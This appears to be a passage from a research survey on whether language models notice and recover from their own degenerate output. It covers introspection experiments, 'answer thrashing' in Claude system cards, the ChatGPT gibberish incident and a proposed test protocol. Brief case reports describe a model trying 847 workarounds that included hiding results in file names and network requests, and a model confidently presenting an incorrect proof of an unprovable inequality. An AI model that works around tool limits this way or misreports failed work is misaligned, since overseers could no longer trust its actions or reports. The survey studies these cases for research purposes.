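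Counting only open restarts misses cases where a model returns to the subject without comment. The researchers tried a second judge to catch these silent recoveries, but it was unreliable, so they did not use it for their results. Answers that it rated 8 or more out of 10 for recovery averaged 3.3 when a human reader rated them.

Adjusting the steering strength hides another kind of silent recovery, in which a model's later layers cancel out much of the steering and the model never needs to write "wait". When this happens, the researchers increase the strength until the model's first attempts score about 30. Models may well correct disturbances this way to some extent. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that models keep writing coherent text when their hidden states are disturbed.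 They describe regions, or "basins", along steering directions, and find that steering moves the hidden states from one basin to another.

The disturbed answers were also mostly sensible text about the wrong subject, which this report does not count as nonsense. Restarts were most common at moderate steering strengths and became rarer as stronger steering made the text repetitive. The researchers applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used, to keep the model out of loops. Their results are therefore weak evidence about loops, which models usually fail to leave at low temperature.

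### Noticing a disturbance before it reaches the text

In other experiments, researchers ask a model about a disturbance before it has written anything that could reveal it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their hidden states and would do so in half of the trials. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the hidden state for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for many other words. He then added this vector to the model's hidden state while the model answered whether it detected an injected thought.

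A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the thought correctly. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

The order matters because a model can also infer the answer from its own words. With injections at later layers, Opus 4.1 sometimes first denied detecting anything, then wrote "my typical amphitheaters wait, that's odd" and changed its answer. This resembles the restarts in McKenzie and colleagues' study. When the injection was too strong, the model often produced garbled text instead of reporting a problem.

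Opus 4.1 rarely noticed injections when it had no warning of them. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept. A model also gets no warning when its text starts to break down in ordinary use.

Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine Claude models tested, did best. Among the others, performance did not closely follow general ability. Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes, and Lindsey says the models differ in too many ways to identify what causes any difference in performance.

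### An alarm without a diagnosis

Open models can also report injections, but they are much worse at identifying what was injected. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 percent. Qwen identified the right concept in at most 13.9 percent and Llama in at most 12.9 percent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama 50, so their true false-alarm rates could be up to about 10 and 6 percent.

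"Apple" made up 75 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses. Correct guesses tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, the model reported injections almost as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

Even this needs some caution, because injections make models more likely to agree with strange claims. At one setting, Qwen said yes in 16 percent of coherent answers when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At some layers, it reported injections in itself clearly more often, and the researchers first took this as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. They withdrew that interpretation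 after finding that a longer prompt about Qwen itself lowered the rate as much as asking about another model did.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which an unusual prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection here too, even after instructions explaining the difference. Their reports therefore seem to reflect a general sense that something is odd.

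A general signal that something is wrong could still help a model recognise nonsense. The model could stop writing a recipe that had gone wrong without knowing why, although it would have to find the fault to repair it. These experiments don't show whether nonsense triggers such a signal, because Lederman and Mahowald left garbled answers out of their detection rates, which removes the trials in which the disturbance had turned the text into nonsense.

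Detecting such a disturbance does not require hundreds of billions of parameters. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that also process images. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61 percent of concept injections and 9 percent of random ones, and gave no false reports when nothing was injected, but it named the concept in only 3.3 percent of trials. These rates can't be compared directly with those of the larger models, because the prompts and injection settings differed.

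Training has a large effect on detection, even at a fixed model size. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested OLMo-3.1-32B after each stage of its training. The pretrained model and the version trained on example answers often claimed to detect an injection, but no more often when there was one than when there wasn't. False alarms almost disappeared only after direct preference optimisation, while some correct reports remained. G. and Lindsey found that lower entropy on a model's own text first appears one stage earlier in the closely related OLMo-3, so the two signals probably have different origins.

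The same study found that training can also hide the ability. Gemma3-27B reported 10.8 percent of injections at a moderate strength. After the researchers removed the direction in its hidden states associated with refusing requests, it reported 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They suggest that models learn in post-training to deny having thoughts. Qwen3-235B detected more injections than the unmodified Gemma3-27B, and under a wider range of prompts, but the two models come from different families, so the gap could also be due to training that hides the ability.

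### Disowning a word the model did not choose

Lindsey also tested whether Claude models check their output against what they had been about to write. A model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but he prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

Injecting the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, before the prefilled word, made Opus 4.1 accept the word as intended more often. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have this effect, and neither did injecting bread after the prefill. The model's judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier hidden states, not just on the visible text. Opus 4 and 4.1 again showed the largest effect, though many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

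This kind of check would probably catch some kinds of nonsense better than others. It would often catch words drawn at a high temperature, because they would not match what the model had been about to write. A loop could pass the check every time, because each repetition could be what the model had been about to write, and a larger model with a better check would then be no more likely to stop.

### Errors that lead to more errors

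A model may also treat its earlier mistakes as a pattern to follow. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this by having models keep a running total. The prompt listed common words with a number for each, such as 12 for one and −5 for another. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to the total without writing out any working.

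If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability $p$ and never corrects itself, the number of turns after which its chance of a faultless run falls to $s$ is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s=0.5$, an accuracy of 99 percent per turn gives about 69 turns, and 99.9 percent gives about 693. A small gain in accuracy lets a model go much longer without making mistakes, even if it is no better at noticing them.

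The larger models did keep going for longer. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and all except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But accuracy fell as the task went on. Even Qwen3-32B's chance of a faultless run dropped below 50 percent within 15 turns, which implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5 percent per turn.

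Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. They scored each turn by whether the new total followed from the previous one. If the previous total was wrongly given as 40 and the next number was −5, then 35 counted as correct, so an earlier error did not by itself make the next answer wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell steadily as the share of earlier errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning.

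Larger models were better at staying accurate over many turns, but no better at coping with errors in their earlier answers. When the earlier answers were all correct, accuracy at turn 100 rose with model size and was nearly perfect for Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which have 235 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Accuracy still fell in all three when the history contained errors. The paper says at one point that self-conditioning increases with size, but this may partly be because a model that starts near 100 percent has further to fall.

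The researchers suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, including a pattern of mistakes. This fits Yan and colleagues' finding that repetition raises probabilities more in larger LLaMA models. It doesn't contradict the restarts of Llama-3.3-70B, because a paragraph about body positions in an answer about probability is much easier to spot than a wrong total among a hundred numbers. The models also had no room to write "wait", and the score would count a silent return to the true total as wrong, because that answer would not follow from the previous one.

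With reasoning switched on, by contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made reasoning models favour correct answers over likely continuations. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so each turn started relatively fresh. The reasoning that the researchers read did not refer back to earlier answers, so the models may have avoided the effect by ignoring the errors rather than recognising them.

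Asking models to look for errors helped less. When prompted to check the previous total at each turn, Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made mistakes while checking. Removing older turns from the context worked better for a Gemma3 model with 12 billion parameters, because this also removed most of its errors. Older turns can be removed only when the task does not depend on them.

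Similar failures occur when models act as agents, taking many steps with tools or in simulated settings. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 percent resembled self-conditioning. One agent kept rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures depend on the researchers' reading of each case, and they can't establish that earlier mistakes caused later ones without a comparison to the same run free of the earlier mistakes.

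## Cases from frontier models in training and use

Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which the company describes its tests of each new model, include transcripts in which Claude models call an answer wrong and then give it again. These models are far more capable than the open models in most of the experiments on loops and self-correction.

### Writing 48 when the answer is 24

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the clearest example. During reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and earns a reward when its answer matches a stored solution. One of these problems asked for the area of a triangle. Opus 4.6 worked out more than once that the area was 24 but kept giving it as 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and later "I JUST TYPED 48 AGAIN", and suggested that a demon had possessed it. It then derived 24 once more and gave 48 as its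 final answer.

Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". The text counts as nonsense because the model keeps returning to the same step and the last two lines contradict each other.

The correct area was 24, but the stored solution was 48, so training had rewarded the model for the wrong answer. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with this kind of mistake. Its researchers examined the triangle transcript with an attribution graph, which traces the internal features that contributed to an output. The graph led from the answer back to a "say 48" feature that was active in the problem statement. They also used an activation oracle, which describes hidden states in words. Its explanation for one token in the problem statement included "the standard answer is 48". Both results suggest that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

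In this case, the model recognised its error and still did not recover. It said which number was wrong and gave the right one, which is more specific than a general "wait". It also wrote the correct answer, 24, several times. But each time it restated the answer, it could produce the memorised number, 48, again. Suppose the chance of that is always 70 percent. Then the final line also has a 70 percent chance of saying 48, however many earlier slips the model has corrected, because noticing one slip does not make the next less likely.

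The model may have given up before the last 48 rather than typed it by mistake, since it had written shortly before that it would type 48 because its fingers were "possessed". Either way, its stated judgment did not determine its final answer.

Anyone reading the transcript can see that 24 has turned into 48, so the transcript is not evidence of privileged access. The model also explained the error poorly, calling it an accident when Anthropic's analysis points to a memorised answer. When Lindsey injected a concept into Claude Opus 4.1, the model became more likely to accept a matching prefilled word as intended, but Opus 4.6 disowned 48 even though its "say 48" feature was active. Opus 4.6 may have been judging the answer against its written calculation, though one transcript is not enough to establish this.

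### Internal signs of the conflict

Anthropic also looked for features linked to emotions in Opus 4.6. One feature, for panic and anxiety, was active during thrashing but also during many long stretches of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that this feature was relevantly active in about 0.5 percent of training episodes, which is not the rate of thrashing. A feature for admitting slips, such as typing errors, was also active in many thrashing transcripts. It is closer to a sign that the model recognised its errors, but it may only have responded to the model's written admissions.

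Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, shows how such signals change over time. On average across 40 examples of thrashing, the representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. The representations of "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite.

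The timing fits an internal signal that something has gone wrong. But the researchers averaged only cases of thrashing, so the result does not show how often the same pattern occurs in sound answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also warns that emotion representations respond to the wording and context of a text. An angry passage by another author might produce the same readings.

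### How often it happens

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 1 in 10,000 of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. The rate was about 70 percent lower than in Opus 4.6's training, which implies about 1 in 3,000 for the earlier model. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right response in the text meant for the user. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer.

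The newer cases also changed Anthropic's explanation. Mythos Preview thrashed over variable names in code as well as over final answers, so a memorised wrong solution could not always be the cause. Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause the conflict.

The lower rate does not show that Mythos Preview was better at recognising its errors. Anthropic counts a case as thrashing only if the model shows that it is aware of the problem. The rate $r$ therefore depends on two things:

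$$r=c\times n$$

The thrashing rate is $c \times n$, where $c$ is the share of transcripts in which the model repeatedly writes a word other than the one it was aiming for, and $n$ is the share of those cases in which it comments on this. If $c$ is 4 in 10,000 and $n$ is 0.75, the rate is 3 in 10,000. It could fall to 1 in 10,000 because these cases became rarer, or because the model noticed only a quarter of them instead of three quarters. A small model that never noticed would have a rate of zero. Anthropic reports only the combined rate, so readers cannot tell from its figures whether $c$ or $n$ changed.

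Thrashing seems to be mostly a product of training. Anthropic saw no such distressed behaviour in ordinary trial use of Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes something similar in deployed copies of Mythos 5. Early prototypes of a safeguard against using the model to build competing AI systems altered its capabilities while it was running. This caused repeated reasoning failures that Anthropic compares to thrashing. The launched version of the safeguard did not increase apparent distress, and Anthropic later replaced it with one that passes such requests to another model. An outside disturbance may therefore have a similar effect to a memorised answer, much as steering led Llama-3.3-70B to break off and restart.

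### Models that keep reopening a decision

In its more recent system cards, Anthropic tracks a broader behaviour called sustained uncertainty. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines this as committing to an answer and then changing it at least ten times. In one example, Opus 5 found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and switched between them 30 times before choosing. This is indecision rather than thrashing, in which a model has settled on one answer but another keeps displacing it.

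Opus 4.8 behaved similarly when deciding which host names a program should accept. It declared its choice "FINAL", reopened the question, wrote "I'm going to STOP second-guessing" and then changed its answer again. The model seems to have recognised that it was in a loop, but it continued even after saying it would stop.

Sustained uncertainty was much more common than thrashing. It appeared in over 10 percent of sampled transcripts early in Opus 4.8's post-training, but never in more than 4 percent for Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of the models measured. Mythos 5.1 was three to five times as likely to express distress in responses with many reversals. Almost all the distress arose on tasks that were hard or whose answers were hard to verify, and only about 1 percent came from broken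 or impossible tasks.

These differences between models can't be attributed to size, because training could also explain them. In Opus 4.8, sustained uncertainty declined over post-training while the model's size stayed the same. Anthropic did not penalise the model for expressing doubt, so it believes that the model became less uncertain and didn't just express less uncertainty. Fewer of the tasks may also be hard for more capable models.

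Mythos Preview provides two examples of long runs of failure. In one, a command-line tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. Its methods included hiding results in file names and network requests, and one of its code comments read "This is getting desperate". The comment was accurate, but continuing was not necessarily nonsense, because the model was trying new methods and one might have worked.

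The other example is closer to a loop. Anthropic asked the model to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. The model quickly noticed that the problem was underspecified and wrote several times that it was stuck. It then switched to a trivial version of the problem, went over that approach 56 times, and confidently presented an incorrect proof. A model that recognises a problem early may therefore still fail to take it into account in its final answer.

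### The ChatGPT fault of February 2024

An older case had a different cause. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users answers that started normally and turned into gibberish. OpenAI fixed the problem within about a day. In its incident report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the company blamed an update that introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. On some hardware, the software calculated these numbers slightly wrongly, producing word sequences that made no sense.

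Opus 4.6 wrote 48 because of something it had learned, whereas ChatGPT's gibberish came from a fault in the software that ran the model. The gibberish is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would have written without the fault.

OpenAI's report does not mention any answer in which ChatGPT commented on its own gibberish. Even if there was none, that would be weak evidence that the model failed to recognise the problem, because any remark about the nonsense would have passed through the same faulty step and could have come out garbled too. A fair test would give the broken text to a working copy of the model and ask whether the text made sense.

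### The seahorse emoji

In a better-known example from 2025, users found that several chatbots gave confused answers when asked for a seahorse emoji. No such emoji existed, but the models often stated that it did. They would output a fish or horse emoji, call it wrong and try again, sometimes many times. Some eventually answered that there was no seahorse emoji.

Theia Vogel, a programmer, investigated this in a blog post, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). She converted the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B into next-token predictions at successive layers. The middle layers seemed to combine the ideas of "seahorse" and "emoji", as they would for an emoji that exists. Because no token matches that combination, the final step selects a similar one, such as a fish. On this account, the model can detect the mistake only after the wrong emoji is in its text.

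As with thrashing, noticing the error does not remove its cause. The model can reject the fish emoji, but it still has no seahorse emoji to output on the next attempt. It can recover only if it stops treating the seahorse emoji as real. Vogel's layer-by-layer analysis covers only one 70-billion-parameter model, so it does not show whether smaller models notice the wrong emoji less often or take longer to stop.

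### Why striking transcripts are hard to generalise from

One genuine transcript disproves the claim that a model always stops when it recognises its output as nonsense, but it cannot show how often models fail to stop. If thrashing occurred in 1 in 10,000 training transcripts, a million transcripts would contain about 100 cases, and a company would naturally publish one of the most vivid. Anthropic also cut passages from the transcripts it printed, so readers cannot count every attempt or see how much ordinary reasoning came between them.

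These cases also cannot show whether size matters, because the Claude models' sizes are undisclosed and their training differs. For the triangle problem, a size comparison would need a small and a large model that had learned the wrong answer equally well. Otherwise, the small model might avoid thrashing because it had never memorised 48 or could not work out that the answer was 24.

Some of the models' remarks are also better evidence of recognition than others. A phrase such as "wait" may be only a habit from training. A complaint about typing 48 again is stronger evidence because it correctly identifies the error, although its mention of fingers must come from human writing. One check would be to prefill a solution that correctly ends in 24 and see whether the model still produces the complaint.

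## How to run a fair test across sizes

No study yet seems to have had small and large models judge both their own nonsense and each other's. The proposed protocol below would do this by combining methods that researchers have used separately, some on nonsense and some on other judgments, such as whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

An experimenter collects nonsensical and coherent passages from several sizes of the same model, has people label them, and gives every passage to every model. The experimenter then takes the same four measurements on each passage.

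### Step 1: choose models that differ mainly in size

The best models for this test would differ only in parameter count. Few released models come close, but the OLMo series from the research institute Ai2 is a good start. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists versions of OLMo 2 with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Anyone can download each size at four stages: after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation and at the end of training. These 16 models are enough to compare sizes at the same stage and to see how each size changes during training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer generation with 7 and 32 billion parameters, also with public data, code and intermediate versions.

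The Apertus 1.5 models have a wider size gap, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. However, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller model had about 4 trillion tokens of additional pretraining and the larger one about 2 trillion. The smaller model also went through a final alignment stage that the larger one skipped, and the two learned from different preference data. An experimenter can avoid the differences in alignment stages and preference data by using the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, but the difference in pretraining remains.

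Other current families are less well matched. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 has versions with about 2, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion parameters, but the 12-billion one handles images and sound differently, and the largest was pretrained without audio. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 includes models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) used in its experiments. Ministral 3 is a poor choice because, as *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) explains, its developers made all three sizes by cutting down a 24-billion-parameter model and training the results to imitate it.

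Outsiders often can't check whether two sizes of a model were trained on the same data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements for disclosing how pretraining was done. The 14 fully open releases each met 14 to 18 of these requirements. The other 27, which published little beyond the model's parameters, each met 1 to 10, and none of them gave a full breakdown of the training data by subject.

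Pythia gives the cleanest comparison of size alone, since all its models saw the same data in the same order. Ai2 released a more recent alternative, Olmicro, on 30 November 2026, with five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents it as a successor to suites like Pythia, which use one training recipe at several sizes. Both suites consist of small pretrained models with no assistant training, so they suit tests of probabilities and hidden states better than tests that prompt a model for a judgement.

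### Step 2: collect broken and sound passages

Each model should write its own nonsense, because text that an experimenter invents may not resemble real breakdowns. The prompts should cover everyday subjects, such as recipes, repair instructions and short stories, so that ordinary readers can judge the answers. Low temperatures will produce mostly loops, and high temperatures will produce mostly scrambled text. Contradictions are more likely to appear in long answers at normal settings.

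If larger models rarely loop on these prompts, the experimenter can test them under conditions more likely to cause looping. Du and Tanaka-Ishii had models continue a comma-separated list of random English names. Qwen2-7B's continuations showed signs of degeneration, while those of the larger Yi1.5-34B did not.

All models need the same prompts, temperatures and length limits. Pipis and colleagues kept each model's default sampling limits and let their reasoning models write up to 30,000 tokens, but one small assistant could write only 3,000. They also required 20 repeats to count an output as a loop in reasoning models but only 10 in assistants, whose answers were shorter. These choices make sense for a survey of many models, but they could create or hide a difference in a comparison by size.

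For each broken passage, the experimenter looks for a sound answer by the same model to the same prompt, which also matches the topic and much of the style. Both are then cut to the same length. If the broken passage runs for 300 words and the fault starts at word 150, it should be paired with the first 300 words of the sound answer. Cutting them this way removes the clues from length and position that may have helped the loop probes.

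Passages from the same prompt have to stay together when the experimenter splits the data into training and test sets for a probe. Laubrock (2026) followed a similar rule in *Represented but misread*, a study of whether models can tell human from AI writing, so that no result could depend on recognising a topic.

### Step 3: have people label the passages without knowing who wrote them

At least three people should read each passage without knowing which model wrote it or at what temperature. They label it as sound, looping, scrambled, contradictory or unclear, and mark the sentence where any fault begins. They should ignore false statements, because a wrong cooking time does not turn a recipe into nonsense. They should also label the passages presumed sound, since some will contain contradictions that nobody noticed.

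The labels are useful only if the readers mostly agree. A common measure of this is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the readers disagreed and $D_e$ is how much they would have disagreed by chance. If 8 percent of label pairs differ and 48 percent would differ by chance, alpha is $1-0.08/0.48$, or 0.83. Perfect agreement gives 1. De Langis and colleagues reached 0.835 when three people sorted contradictions in short stories into two types. Agreement could well be lower on the longer and messier passages in this test.

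Two automatic checks can catch careless labels. One is the share of two-word sequences that have already appeared in the text. Du and Tanaka-Ishii found an average of 0.45 in encyclopedia articles and 0.99 in explicitly repetitive text. The other is how much a program such as gzip can shrink the text. Forty copies of "Add them to the pot and stir." take up about 1,200 characters, which gzip would reduce to a few dozen bytes by storing the sentence once and referring back to it.

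Neither check can replace the readers, because a recipe that contradicts itself is no more repetitive than a good one and compresses about as well. Repetition counts also depend on how a text is written down. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii converted Japanese novels to a purely phonetic script, the share of repeated pairs rose from 0.60 to 0.78. The experimenter should therefore split every model's text into words the same way, instead of using each model's own tokens.

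### Step 4: have every model judge every model's text

Centrally, each model judges its own passages and those of every other model. Suppose a small and a large model get the following balanced accuracies, where guessing gives 50 percent.

| Judge | Small model's text | Large model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 55% |
| Large model | 90% | 70% |

When both models judge the same text, the large model leads by 30 points on the small model's text and by 15 points on its own. If each model had judged only its own text, the small model would have scored 60 percent and the large model 70 percent, a gap of 10 points. That gap understates the difference between them because the large model's nonsense is harder to detect, as both judges' lower scores on it show.

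The same table can test whether models have an advantage on their own text. The small judge loses 5 points when it moves from the small model's text to the large model's. If the harder text cost both judges the same, the large judge would fall from 90 to 85 percent. It actually scores 70, which is 15 points lower than expected. Statisticians call such a departure an interaction, and half of it is $S$, the average advantage on a model's own text:

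$$S=\frac{(70+60)-(90+55)}{2}=-7.5$$

$S$ is negative, so there is no sign of such an advantage here. This does not prove that models are worse at judging themselves, because the small judge is already close to guessing and has little room to get worse when the text gets harder. That alone could make $S$ negative.

Two models give only one estimate of the interaction, but the four sizes of OLMo 2 give 16 combinations of judge and writer. The experimenter can then fit a simple model to the scores:

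$$D_{rw}=\mu+a_r+b_w+\gamma\,\mathbf{1}[r=w]+e_{rw}$$

In this equation, $D_{rw}$ is the score of judge $r$ on writer $w$'s text, $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_r$ is the judge's skill, $b_w$ is how easy the writer's text is to judge, and $e_{rw}$ is error. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[r=w]$ is 1 when a model judges itself and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the advantage a model has when judging its own text.

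Researchers have used crossed designs to study whether models rate their own answers too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Comparing judges on the same answer matters because a good model may rank its own work highly simply because the work is good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing each judge with a trusted "gold" judge, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) subtracts how often the model's answer was actually better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same difference for six unrelated judges. In a test of nonsense, each model's judgements can be compared with the readers' labels.

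To separate self-recognition from role bias, the test should show each model every passage twice, once labelled as its own and once as another model's. Without the label, a model may not recognise its own work. In Laubrock's pilot study, GPT-5.4 identified at most 7 percent of its own chat messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14 percent.

### Step 5: take four measurements on each passage

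Taking all four measurements on the same passages shows whether a model has an internal signal that it fails to use.

Surprisal is the simplest to measure. The experimenter gives each model the prompt and the passage and averages the surprisal over the passage. The results for loops and scrambled text have to stay separate, because loops lower surprisal and scrambled text raises it.

For the second measurement, the experimenter trains a linear probe on each model's hidden states and tests it on passages from new prompts. The experimenter should also give the same task to a simple classifier that only counts words. Laubrock found that word counts separated human from AI chat messages at least as well as the probes did. If word counts also detect nonsense at least as well as a probe, the probe's success shows only that the text contains obvious clues.

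The probe should also be tested on a kind of nonsense absent from its training. If a probe trained on loops also detects contradictions, that is evidence of a general signal for nonsense. But probes may not transfer to new kinds of text. Laubrock found that probes trained to recognise AI-written news ranked chat messages in the wrong order, because features typical of AI text in one collection were typical of human text in the other.

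The third measurement is a stated judgment. The experimenter asks whether the passage makes sense and, as with P(True), compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$L=\ln P(\text{"nonsense"})-\ln P(\text{"sense"})$$

This gives a graded score even if the model would always write the same answer. The test needs to present the options in both orders. When Laubrock asked the pretrained OLMo 2 7B whether chat messages came from a human or an AI, the model answered "AI" for 89 percent of them with the options in one order and for none with the order reversed.

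The last measurement is whether the model recovers without being asked about the fault. The experimenter cuts the passage off shortly after the fault begins, prefills it as the start of the model's answer, and lets the model continue it several times. Readers who do not know which model wrote each continuation then check whether it returns to the task and whether it identifies the fault. Identifying the fault is better evidence of recognition than only returning to the task. The model should also continue the sound passages, to show how often it interrupts one without cause. These runs must be separate from those that ask the model for a judgment, since a question about nonsense could prompt it to look for some.

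### Telling good judgment from a habit of saying yes

Suppose a small model flags 90 percent of nonsense passages and 80 percent of sound ones, while a large model flags 70 percent of nonsense passages and 5 percent of sound ones. The small model calls almost everything nonsense, so it would seem better only if the experimenter didn't check the sound passages.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to give one answer. Let $H$ be the share of nonsense that a model flags, and $F$ the share of sound text that it flags by mistake. The two standard measures are

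$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $z(0.05)$ is −1.64. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and 0 means none. The response bias $c$ is negative when a model flags too readily and positive when it flags too rarely.

| Model | Nonsense flagged | Sound text flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
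|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 80% | 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44 | −1.06 |
| Large | 70% | 5% | 0.52 + 1.64 = 2.17 | 0.56 |

(The sums use unrounded values.) The large model is much better at telling nonsense from sound text, although it catches less of the nonsense.

A single accuracy figure can hide such differences. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 at deciding when to call a software tool, although one rarely called the tool and the other usually did. The researchers also asked 44 open models whether a given object would help in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. Discrimination generally rose with size within a family, but response bias depended more on the particular model. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had opposite biases. A comparison of how often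 small and large models flag nonsense could therefore mostly reflect their biases.

Response bias also affects the test for self-recognition. Suppose a model flags 70 percent of another model's nonsense and 30 percent of that model's sound text, but only 50 percent of its own nonsense and 15 percent of its own sound text. Its $d'$ is 1.05 on the other model's text and 1.04 on its own, so it tells nonsense from sound text almost equally well in both, but flags its own text less readily. The 20-point drop in nonsense caught could be mistaken for a weaker ability to recognise its own faults, so the interaction in Step 4 needs to be calculated separately for $d'$ and $c$.

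$d'$ can also be negative. In Laubrock's study, several models rated human text as more AI-like than AI text. Similarly, a model that rates predictable text as good could rate loops as more sensible than normal answers. It would then have a negative $d'$ on loops and a positive one on scrambled text, and averaging the two would hide both results.

If a model flags none of 100 sound passages, $z(0)$ is minus infinity. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of passages, which turns 0 out of 100 into 0.5 out of 101 and gives a $z$ of −2.58. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used this type of correction to study when models refuse requests.

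The formula for $d'$ assumes that a model's evidence varies equally for nonsense and for sound text. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that this did not hold for any model it tested. When the assumption fails, $d'$ depends on how readily the model flags text. The same judge could flag about 96 percent of nonsense and 80 percent of sound text when lenient (quick to flag), but 58 percent of nonsense and 5 percent of sound text when strict. Its $d'$ would rise from about 0.9 to 1.9 with no change in ability. Since the small model in the example is lenient and the large one strict, part of the gap between 0.44 and 2.17 could come from that difference. The experimenter should therefore also use the graded score $L$ to calculate AUROC, which does not depend on any single cut-off.

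### Confounds and controls

Small and large models differ in other ways that could produce a gap in their scores.

| Confound | How it could look like an effect of size | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | The large model had better training as an assistant | Compare sizes at the same training stage, with the same prompt |
| Compression | Only the large model runs at reduced precision | Run all models at the same precision |
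| Prompt wording | One wording happens to suit the large model | Use several wordings, including reversed questions |
| Context length | Long passages strain the small model's memory | Keep passages well within every model's limit and report results by length |
| Instruction-following | The small model misunderstands the question | Add an easy question in the same format |
| Learned restart phrases | The large model writes "wait" out of habit | Count restarts in sound passages and check whether the model returns to the task |

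Post-training is the most serious of these, and the direction of its effect is hard to predict. Laubrock compared six pretrained models with their post-trained versions on identical prompts. Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average when the models judged who had written a text. It greatly improved several models at judging whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, a task their pretrained versions had done badly. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus models that Laubrock followed through training, the change in authorship judgments came mostly during supervised fine-tuning. A comparison of sizes therefore needs versions of each model from before and after that stage.

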